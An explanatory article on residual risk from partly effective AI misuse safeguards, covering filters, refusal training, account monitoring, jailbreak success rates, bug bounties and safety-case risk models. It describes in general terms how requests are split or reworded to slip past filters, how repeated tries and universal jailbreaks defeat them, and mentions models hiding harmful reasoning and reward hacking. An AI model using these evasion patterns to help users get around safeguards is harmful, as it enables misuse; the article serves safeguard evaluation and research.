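# Residual risk from partly effective AI safeguards

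## What is residual risk, and what do AI safeguards do?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures to reduce it. Engineers have long used the term for machines and household goods, and AI developers now use it for chatbots. A chatbot answers typed requests with a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by processing a very large amount of human writing. A model that can explain to a student how a virus spreads can sometimes also help a person who wants to spread one. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. These safeguards prevent much of that help, but none works every time. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

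### Hazard, harm and risk

Standards bodies defined residual risk before today's chatbots existed. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a guide for people drafting safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains once measures to reduce it are in place.

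When small children visit a house with a garden pond, the pond is the hazard and a drowning is the harm. The severity is extreme. The likelihood depends on how often children come near the water, how often one falls in, and whether an adult is close enough to pull the child out. A fence lowers the likelihood by keeping most children away from the water most of the time, but it doesn't make a drowning any less severe. The residual risk is the risk that remains with the fence in place, because somebody may forget to latch the gate or a child may climb over.

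ISO/IEC rank protective measures in a fixed order: first designing out the hazard (filling in the pond), then guards (the fence), then information for users (a warning sign). They rank them this way because experience shows that "even well-designed guards and protective devices can fail or be violated" and that people ignore instructions. Nearly everything AI developers do against misuse is a guard. Designing out the hazard would mean building a model that never learned the dangerous material. Developers try to do this by removing harmful text from the training data, but the datasets are huge, the sorting makes mistakes, and much of the knowledge has honest uses. Programming skill, for example, is needed to write both good and malicious software.

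The guide also treats some residual risk as a feature of every product, so its presence alone does not prove fault. It defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, given society's current values. ISO/IEC advise manufacturers to sell a "protective helmet" rather than a "safety helmet", because buyers may take the second name as a promise of safety. Makers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that readily predictable human behaviour can bring about (courts have their own test for this). It is highly predictable that some people will ask a chatbot for help with a crime.

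The engineering dictionary entry *residual risk* (IEC, 2013) separates the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user has taken measures too. This distinction suits AI because companies often offer the public products built on another company's model. If the model is closed, meaning that its developer runs it on its own computers and lets others send requests to it, filters usually come built in. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that businesses building on open models have to find and add more of the protection themselves.

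AI developers have adopted the engineering practice of assessing risk twice. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of their most capable models. These documents commonly call for developers to evaluate what a model can do without safeguards, then analyse the residual risk with safeguards in place or make a structured argument that the system is safe enough. They typically don't include numerical risk limits like those used in aviation or nuclear power. A developer can therefore follow its own document and still be unable to tell an outsider how large the remaining risk is.

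### One request, four safeguards

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to poison a colleague without anyone finding out. On a typical hosted service, four safeguards can act on his request, one after another.

The first is an input classifier. A classifier, or filter, is a separate and usually smaller system that labels text as harmful or harmless and can block it. This one receives the man's message before the main model does, and it would very probably block a request as blunt as his. But it judges only the words, and a harmful request can be worded harmlessly or split into pieces that are each harmless alone. The company that hosts the chatbot runs the filter and pays for the extra computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filters on requests and answers as a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, but notes that some attacks defeat them.

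If the message gets through, the model itself may decline it because of refusal training. In the most common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rate highly. Developers add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to refuse them. The model processes the whole conversation, so it has more context than a filter that reads one message at a time. However, training can only cover so many examples, and good behaviour does not always carry over to situations unlike them. Some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in the training data. Developers also need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, so they usually fix a weakness only after somebody has found it.

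Before release, refusal training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It is therefore the only one of the four safeguards included in an open-weight model, a model whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can run it. Anyone can also retrain such a model to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

If the model does answer the man, an output classifier checks the answer before he can read it. This second filter is useful because a cleverly worded request can still lead to an answer that is plainly instructions for poisoning. The classifier can miss an answer that is dangerous only in combination with others, or one in a form unlike anything it was trained on. The hosting company also runs this classifier, often alongside the input classifier.

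Some developers also monitor the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that correcting a model based on this text may make its reasoning look innocent while its answers remain harmful.

The last safeguard is account monitoring. The company looks for signs of malicious use across a person's conversations, sometimes over weeks, and can restrict or close the account. It may then notice a task that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces, which a filter checking each message separately would let through. Monitoring often comes too late to stop the first answer, but it can prevent later ones. Some misuse is hard to detect at all, and if the company bans the man, he can try another account or another company. Monitoring can also shut out researchers who test safeguards, because their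 conversations look a lot like attacks. There is no account monitoring when the man runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

### Misses, false alarms and jailbreaks

Every safeguard on this route can make two errors. A miss is a harmful request or answer that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it blocks. The miss rate is a share of the harmful traffic, while the false alarm rate is a share of the harmless traffic. Either rate means little without the other, because a filter can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false alarm rate of zero by blocking nothing.

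Both errors have the same cause. The US Government Accountability Office explained in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that misuse is possible because generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. Often the two kinds of request have the same wording. A question about the lethal dose of a common medicine may come from a nurse, a novelist, a poisoner or someone thinking of suicide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a request to explain the main weaknesses of national plans against biological threats. Officials need the answer to fix the plans, but an attacker could use it too. Whatever a safeguard does with such a question, it will be wrong for some of the people who ask it.

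A miss can happen even when a user is not trying to get around the safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to deliberately get past them. Most jailbreaks are narrow and work for one request or one topic. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a whole field, such as biological weapons, though studies differ on how many requests it must work on to count as universal. The distinction matters for risk because an attacker with a universal jailbreak does the hard work once, instead of starting again for each new question, and can then pass the method on to people who could never have found it.

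GAO cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and others as finding that no AI system can be fully secured. Developers patch the jailbreaks they learn about, while attackers look for new ones.

### Why developers stack safeguards

The standard response is layered defence, or defence-in-depth, which uses several safeguards in a row so that one can catch what another lets through. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and a harmful request gets through every slice only where the holes line up.

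Layering safeguards helps much more when they fail independently than when they fail on the same requests. Suppose an input classifier, a refusal-trained model and an output classifier each let through one harmful request in ten. If their failures are independent, only one request in a thousand passes all three. If all three fail on the same requests, one in ten still passes, and two of the layers have added nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes independence in its definition, which refers to layers of *independent* safeguards. Independence is a reasonable hope against careless users, but a much weaker one against an attacker who builds a prompt to beat each layer in turn. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such attacks got through several layers.

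Developers still rely on layers, because the alternative is to trust one safeguard that they know sometimes fails. The stakes rose in 2025, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models after internal tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help with biological weapons. All three reported stronger protections for those models, including real-time monitoring. Some layers are outside the chatbot. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders, which hinders someone who already has dangerous instructions.

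### Whose requests matter most

Most of the concern is about two groups of people. Some intend to harm others, such as fraudsters, people planning an attack, and would-be makers of weapons. Others are vulnerable people whom an answer may hurt, such as a user at risk of self-harm. François and colleagues compare a general-purpose AI system to a hammer, which can cause injury when someone uses it as a weapon or handles it carelessly. ISO/IEC defines a vulnerable consumer as someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information.

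The same safeguards work quite differently for these two groups. A person planning an attack has reason to search for jailbreaks, try again after a refusal and change accounts. A teenager in distress usually does none of that. When a chatbot gives that teenager a dangerous answer, the safeguards have usually failed without anyone trying to bypass them, and expert attackers may never find that failure, even in a long search.

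Blocking also achieves less for vulnerable users. A refusal denies the poisoner the information he wanted, but a bare refusal to someone who mentions suicide may withhold information and still be a bad response. GAO lists a system's failure to discourage a user's interest in self-harm as a possible harm. Closing the account of someone who mentions suicide would make little sense.

### The missing evidence

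There are many safeguards, but it is much less clear how well they work outside the laboratory. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reviewed a year of technical progress and still concluded that "important evidence gaps regarding their real-world effectiveness remain". In medicine, effectiveness means how well a treatment works in ordinary use, as opposed to a controlled trial, and the gap here is of the same kind. Bengio and colleagues attribute it partly to how quickly developers replace models, which leaves researchers little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data. Attackers also change their methods in the meantime. The field has few shared measures of how well a safeguard performs, so results from two companies are hard to compare.

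The full report of February 2026 did not change this judgement. It says that attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate, and it again lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers. It also says that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Some of the missing evidence may therefore exist in company records that outsiders cannot use.

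Nothing suggests that the gap has closed since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, concerns AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own) rather than chat filters. It states that tests before release are not enough to predict how an agent will behave once people are using it.

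## How does a failure rate turn into an amount of risk?

Suppose the missing evidence turned up, and a developer knew for certain that its safeguards let through 5% of serious attempts to get harmful help. It still wouldn't know how much risk remained. That depends on how many people try, what they manage to do with an answer, how much damage they cause, and how much of that damage they would have caused without the chatbot. Risk analysts multiply these quantities together:

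*added harm per year = attempts × chance of getting through × extra chance of harm from an answer × damage per case*

The extra chance of harm is the chance that a person succeeds with the model's answer minus the chance that they would have succeeded without it. The result is a marginal risk, meaning the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. It is also an expected value, or an average over many possible years. An attack with one chance in 10,000 each year of killing a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody dies.

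### Filling in the numbers

In this example, which uses invented figures, a chatbot has 100 million users, and a type of fraud costs the victim $100,000. Each year one user in 100,000 makes a serious effort to get help with the fraud, which gives 1,000 attempts. The safeguards fail in 5% of them, so 50 people get a useful answer. Of people with an answer, 2% succeed at the fraud, compared with 0.5% of people without one. The chatbot therefore adds 50 × 1.5% = 0.75 frauds a year, or $75,000 of damage.

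The developer can measure the 5% fairly directly, at least under test conditions. The other numbers are harder to come by.

| Term | Where the number comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement, plus the attempts that account monitoring happens to catch | Mostly a guess |
| Chance of getting through | Red-teaming | Measured, in tests |
| Chance of harm with an answer | Tests of what the model can do, trials with volunteers, expert judgement | Partly measured |
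| Chance of harm without one | Past incidents, control groups, expert judgement | Partly measured |
| Damage per case | Past incidents, or expert judgement where there are none | Firm for common crimes, a guess for catastrophes |

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, breaks risk down in nearly the same way in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Its three parameters are how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to the end, and how much harm results. SaferAI criticises AI companies' frameworks for setting thresholds on what a model can do, which is only a source of risk, instead of limits on the risk itself.

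SaferAI then applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which presents nine models. Each model splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. Some of the estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Others came from language models simulating experts. Using simulated experts is cheap, but it adds no new observations of what criminals do.

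SaferAI argues that multiplying a measured number by several guesses is still useful because events can prove the result wrong. If someone forecasts that annual damage will exceed $1 billion, others can check, whereas a forecast of "significant" damage fits almost any outcome.

### Relative and absolute reduction

Without safeguards, all 1,000 people in the fraud example would get an answer, and the chatbot would add 15 frauds a year. The safeguards cut this to 0.75. The relative risk reduction, the share of the risk that the safeguards remove, is 95%. The absolute risk reduction, the number of cases they prevent, is 14.25 frauds a year.

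If one user in 1,000 attempts fraud instead of one in 100,000, the same safeguards cut the added frauds from 1,500 to 75. The relative reduction is still 95%, but the residual risk is a hundred times larger. A developer that advertises only the 95% leaves out the number of frauds that remain, which victims would care about.

The relative reduction also depends on which frauds count as the starting risk. Without safeguards there are 20 frauds, including five by people who would have succeeded without the chatbot's help. With safeguards there are 5.75. This is a 71% reduction in all frauds, or a 95% reduction in the frauds the chatbot adds. The absolute reduction is 14.25 either way.

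A failure rate also doesn't account for growth in the number of users. If a developer halves its failure rate while its user base triples, and nothing else changes, the added harm rises by half.

### One try and a hundred tries

So far an attempt has counted as a single event, but a person who is refused can ask again. If a safeguard fails on 0.5% of tries, the chance that it holds 100 times in a row is 0.995 raised to the 100th power, or about 61%. The chance of at least one failure is then about 39%. After 1,000 tries, it is over 99%.

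This calculation requires every try to have the same chance of success, whatever happened on the others. In practice some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and this changes the result a great deal. Here are three ways to arrive at an average of 0.5% per try:

- Every request has a 0.5% chance on each try. After 100 tries each, 39% of the requests have succeeded.
- One request in ten has a 5% chance on each try and the rest have none. After 100 tries, 10% have succeeded.
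- One request in 200 always works and the rest never do. After 100 tries, 0.5% have succeeded, the same as after one.

Someone who blindly repeats attempts against a safeguard with an average failure rate of 0.5% has at most a 39% chance of success, and variation between requests can only lower it. Someone who learns from each refusal or finds a universal jailbreak can have a higher chance.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the variation between requests to forecast how many will succeed after more tries. They assume that the success chances of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded after N tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to N to the power −α, where α is estimated from a small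 test. For example, if half the requests on a list have succeeded after 100 tries each and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 80% will have succeeded after 1,000 tries. If all the requests were equally easy, it would be 99.9%.

When the method used 100 tries per request to predict the result at 1,000, its average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler extrapolation was off by 12 points. The ranking of attack methods also changed with the number of tries. Against one model, a method that did worse than its rival on a single try did better by the fifteenth. Ranking safeguards by single-try attack success rates can therefore put them in the wrong order for an attacker who keeps trying.

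Account bans reduce risk by limiting the number of tries. If a company closes an account after ten suspicious requests, a person with one account and a 0.5% chance of success per try has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. He would need ten accounts to make a hundred tries, and identity checks can make each new account slow to obtain.

With the strongest filters, even the failure rate per try is not very useful, because someone who finds a weakness can keep using it. The time it takes to find one is more informative. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to an older set of Anthropic's filters and found 13 serious weaknesses, or one per 53,000 queries. Each was a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction. Four of the methods worked on all eight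 questions, and the testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours each to find.

### Why the miss rates of layers don't multiply

Two filters that each miss 5% of cases together miss 0.25% (5% × 5%) only if their errors are independent. If they miss exactly the same cases, the joint miss rate stays at 5%.

The joint miss rate of two filters is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second filter's miss rate on the requests the first one missed. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, a first filter that misses 5% lets 500 through. The second filter might also miss 5% of harmful requests overall but 40% of those 500, because wording that gets past one filter tends to get past the other. Then 200 requests get past both, a joint miss rate of 2%, which is eight times the 0.25% found by multiplying the two overall rates. A developer can measure the joint rate by running the second filter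 on the requests the first one missed, but cannot work it out from two separately published miss rates.

Layers are most likely to fail independently when they examine different things. Cunningham and colleagues combined an ordinary text filter with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model writes. The two appeared to pick up different signals, and together they could be more robust than either alone.

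The way layers are connected also matters, because adding a layer can let more harmful exchanges through. To save computing, Cunningham and colleagues also arranged filters in a cascade, where a filter that needs little computing screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one, which decides whether to block. A harmful exchange gets through if either filter misses it. Two filters that each miss 5% of harmful exchanges would together miss 9.75% if their errors were independent. The first filter therefore has to be very sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant sending about a tenth of all traffic to the second filter.

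### What a clean test result proves

If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At a failure rate *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, so at a higher rate, a run with no failures would be surprising.

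A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a million harmful requests would produce 3,000 harmful answers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with something it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. By the rule of three, testers would need 300 million clean trials to show that the rate is no higher than one in a hundred million.

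Even those trials would help only if they resembled real use, because the rule assumes that testers draw their prompts at random from the requests the system will later receive. A fixed list of prompts written by experts is not a random sample of those requests, so a thousand clean results on it are good evidence about how the system handles those prompts, but the rule does not extend them to real use.

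A very small count of failures gives an estimate nearly as uncertain as a count of zero does. Anthropic's testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries to a newer filter that reads each answer together with the request, about half the rate of the older filters. But by the standard calculation, a count of two is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.2 to 7. The newer filter's real rate could be a tenth of the older filters' rate, or the same. The uncertainty is probably larger still, since one tester's queries are hardly independent.

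### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Few people have tried to turn a test result into an estimate of harm. One method is to write a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for AI misuse. An inability case is an argument that the model cannot give dangerous help. Once the model can, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that the safeguards are good enough.

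*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer that translates a failure rate into time. Experts first draw up a set of harmful requests that covers one route to a large-scale harm. A red team then tries to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each tester gets through and how many hours they spend. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the search, so whenever the developer would have banned one, it instead adds the time needed to get a new account to that tester's hours. A separate team finds out how long that takes.

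The developer puts the result into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

*risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the damage per success. The function *p(t)* is the chance that a person succeeds after investing time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient people. The developer computes the risk with the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant, and gets the added risk. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the curve for an assistant without safeguards, apparently by a slip.)

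In this model, safeguards act through *p(t)* and lower risk only by using up people's time. Suppose a beginner needs 60 answers and can use one a day. With an unguarded assistant, he finishes on day 60. If getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 90 days, he doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 150, and by then many people like him have given up.

Red-teaming measures only how much time people lose to the safeguards. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people will keep trying, and the chance of success without AI. They also use tests of the model's abilities to estimate how much an assistant without safeguards would help.

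Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if a universal jailbreak appears after release. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the limit, so a developer that reacts within a month would have time to repair its safeguards or restrict access. Different settings would give a different delay, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary.

They admit that some of the model's six assumptions are false, but think a developer can adjust each one to err on the side of caution. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the number of attempts per year is fixed. A chatbot that makes a crime look feasible may attract people who would never have tried, so SaferAI's cyber models let AI change the number of attackers. The model also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false when one person posts a jailbreak that hundreds of others can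 use.

It also covers only novices with less than $30,000 who spend over two weeks on an attempt, so it leaves out experts and governments. Clymer and colleagues warn that this kind of case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, or where the harm comes too quickly for the developer to react. That rules out most harm to vulnerable users, since one bad answer may be enough to hurt them. Clymer and colleagues call it "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none. That seems fair for comparing two sets of safeguards, because errors in the guessed terms affect both equally. The argument is weaker when a developer uses the output to declare that an AI model's risk is below a fixed limit, because an error in *a* or *D* then directly changes the result.

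A developer that picks the pessimistic value for every guess may end up with an estimate so high that nobody takes it seriously, which Clymer and colleagues call crying wolf. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, sets a minimal standard that checks whether safeguards withstand a base set of popular jailbreak techniques and combinations of them. It leaves deep risk modelling to full safety cases and warns that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure.

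### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The safety case depends on testers finding failures and timing them, but some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, deals with these. A model can give different answers to the same request, so a request that it refuses every time in a short test may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability.

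Small chances add up over many requests. If *n* requests have probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ* of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*). For 10,000 requests that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst requests in a large deployment from the ten highest probabilities in a small test. They put these probabilities on a doubly logarithmic scale and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. The points tend to fall on a straight line, as the extremes of many distributions do, so the researchers extend the line to estimate how bad the worst request in 100,000 should be.

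The test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written requests for each. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is impressive for an extrapolation, but a 1% forecast would count as within a factor of ten whether the true value was 0.1% or 10%. Across all the test sizes, forecasts for the worst request were too low 34% of the time, which understates the risk.

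In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little computation but is only a proxy for useful help. They extrapolated to at most three orders of magnitude more requests than they tested, far short of the scale of a service that handles billions. The simulated attackers did not adapt to refusals, and the test requests came from the same source as the simulated deployment requests. These forecasts also don't cover whether anyone could use the model's answer or what damage would follow.

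Schwarzer and Niekum's results challenge the assumption that requests in testing match those in deployment. They applied the forecast to real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and scored each prompt by the chance that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They attribute part of the problem to kinds of prompt that are too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, because the forecast line then describes only the ordinary prompts. For safeguards, a newly invented jailbreak is such an input. An offensive first word is very different from weapons instructions, so the size of the error may not carry over, but the mechanism would.

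One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the squared error to about a third of its original size, and it did much better in artificial settings.

Other researchers have tried to estimate rare failures without relying on a straight line. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects mathematically for the change. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as six successive one-in-ten events have a combined probability of one in a million. They needed as few as 200 queries, but they studied runaway answers that waste computing power, and their prompts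 came from an artificial distribution. They warn against treating the resulting probabilities as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that stays closer to real use. The company replays past conversations using an unreleased model and counts how often the model misbehaves. After release, the company can compare the forecast with what happened, which makes the method more trustworthy than an extrapolation nobody can check. In a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But as Eshra and colleagues point out, replaying conversations is less precise when the behaviour is very rare, and help with a mass-casualty weapon should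 be among the rarest behaviours.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers the whole chain from attempts to damage. It proposes expected harm as the common unit for misuse limits and separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would occur anyway. It applies SaferAI's method to cyberattacks and biological weapons. Public incident records and simulated attacks were available to calibrate the model for cyberattacks, but the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support even a minimum figure.

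## How often do safeguards fail when testers try to beat them?

Testers can measure the chance of getting past the safeguards more directly than any other term in the formula for added harm. Developers, researchers and government investigators have all tried, with very different results. Anthropic's paid testers spent over 1,700 hours on one set of filters without finding a universal jailbreak. Government investigators took less than 12 hours per chatbot to get help planning an attack from Anthropic's chatbot and three others. Both results can be right, because the testers worked on different systems, sought different things from them and counted different outcomes as failures.

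### Percentages on a fixed set of attacks

The simplest test is to collect jailbreaks, run them against a system and count how many get through. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduced the company's filters of that name. A language model uses a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, to write the examples that train an input classifier and an output classifier.

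The team tested the system on jailbreak attempts kept out of the training data. Without the filters, 86% of the attempts succeeded, meaning the system did not refuse them. With the filters, which were trained to block information about chemical weapons, under 5% succeeded.

Every item in the set was an attempt to get around the safeguards, so the 86% doesn't mean that Claude, Anthropic's model, used to answer most questions about chemical weapons. The percentage depends on how good the collected attacks were, and a set full of old, well-known tricks would make almost any filter look strong. When Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, a probe that reads the model's internal activity missed about 1.4%. This doesn't show that the probe is three times as good as the 2025 filters, because the two sets contained different attacks on different models.

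Some failure rates come from plain requests, with no jailbreak. In the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI put 360 harmful requests to four companies' leading models, asked each one ten times, and counted a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed on none, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on one each, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 on 15. When FAR.AI added jailbreaks, it found 249 universal ones against Gemini and none against GPT-5.6 Sol. So a low failure rate on plain requests is weak evidence of how well a model's safeguards will hold up against someone trying to beat them.

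Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker that collects 17 independent tests of leading models. The percentages in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* cover reward hacking and prompt injection, not misuse. In reward hacking, a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for someone else. Prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model. On misuse, iAfrica reports only that safeguards against chemical and biological requests weaken under sustained pressure, and it gives no figure.

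The 15-attack limit is still sensible, since a success rate depends on the number of tries. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports that Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 tests with Nvidia, whose own model did worst on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have favored Nvidia.

### Hours of human effort

Recorded attacks can't react to a refusal, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues also invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a prototype of the filters through HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to find security flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

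The team estimated from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper claims only "over 3,000". No tester got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. No tester got more than six answers with detail similar to the unrestricted model's. The testers did extract some harmful information, and the prototype refused requests much more often than later versions did.

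One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a mistake in the software around the filters. After the output filter had flagged an answer as harmful, the software went on sending up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Testing the filter alone would not have found this mistake.

Later testing found weaknesses that the first bounty had missed, and Cunningham and colleagues then built three successors to the original design. In the table, a serious weakness is again a method that worked on more than five of the eight test questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that worked on all eight.

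| Anthropic's filters | Queries by testers | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
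| Probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The system in the last row is the one Anthropic considers ready for ordinary use. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one weakness, which took 30 hours to find. The system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the original filters, so the better result didn't come from a bigger filter.

It is uncertain how much better the newest system is than the oldest. If the two were equally weak, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in the newest system in 198,000 queries, and by chance would find one or none about 12% of the time. They found one, which is only suggestive evidence of an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest discovery against the newest system took longer than the fastest against any other. But the fastest of 13 discoveries against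 another system would usually be quicker than a single discovery against the newest, even if both systems were equally hard to break.

The team also changed the questions and the payment scheme for the cascade in the third row. The filters protected different Claude models across the rows, but Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that the filters determine most of a system's robustness.

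According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in that row therefore describes only the results of the bounty's participants. The zero in the fourth row comes from the same kind of bounty, so it does not show that expert teams would also fail.

Other outside testers have had similar success. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports getting past every real-time safeguard in a test of new OpenAI safeguards, even though it judged them stronger than those on earlier models such as o3. OpenAI addressed the weakness before releasing the model. When a test leads to improvements like this, its published failure rate no longer describes the safeguards in use.

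The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of government tests of leading models, which began in November 2023. Testers found weaknesses in every system they tried, and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. This suggests that safeguards can improve quickly when a developer works on them. But the ratio is little help in judging risk without the number of hours involved. Forty times 15 minutes is ten hours, which a hobbyist can spare, while forty times ten hours is ten weeks of full-time work.

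### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to express robustness as a sum of money. Its researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in over 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers ran all 1,500 against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

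To save money, FAR.AI tested the combinations in stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per field and kept those that succeeded on at least four. It then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. Finally, it tried the combinations that were left on all 72 requests in the field, and called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

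| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

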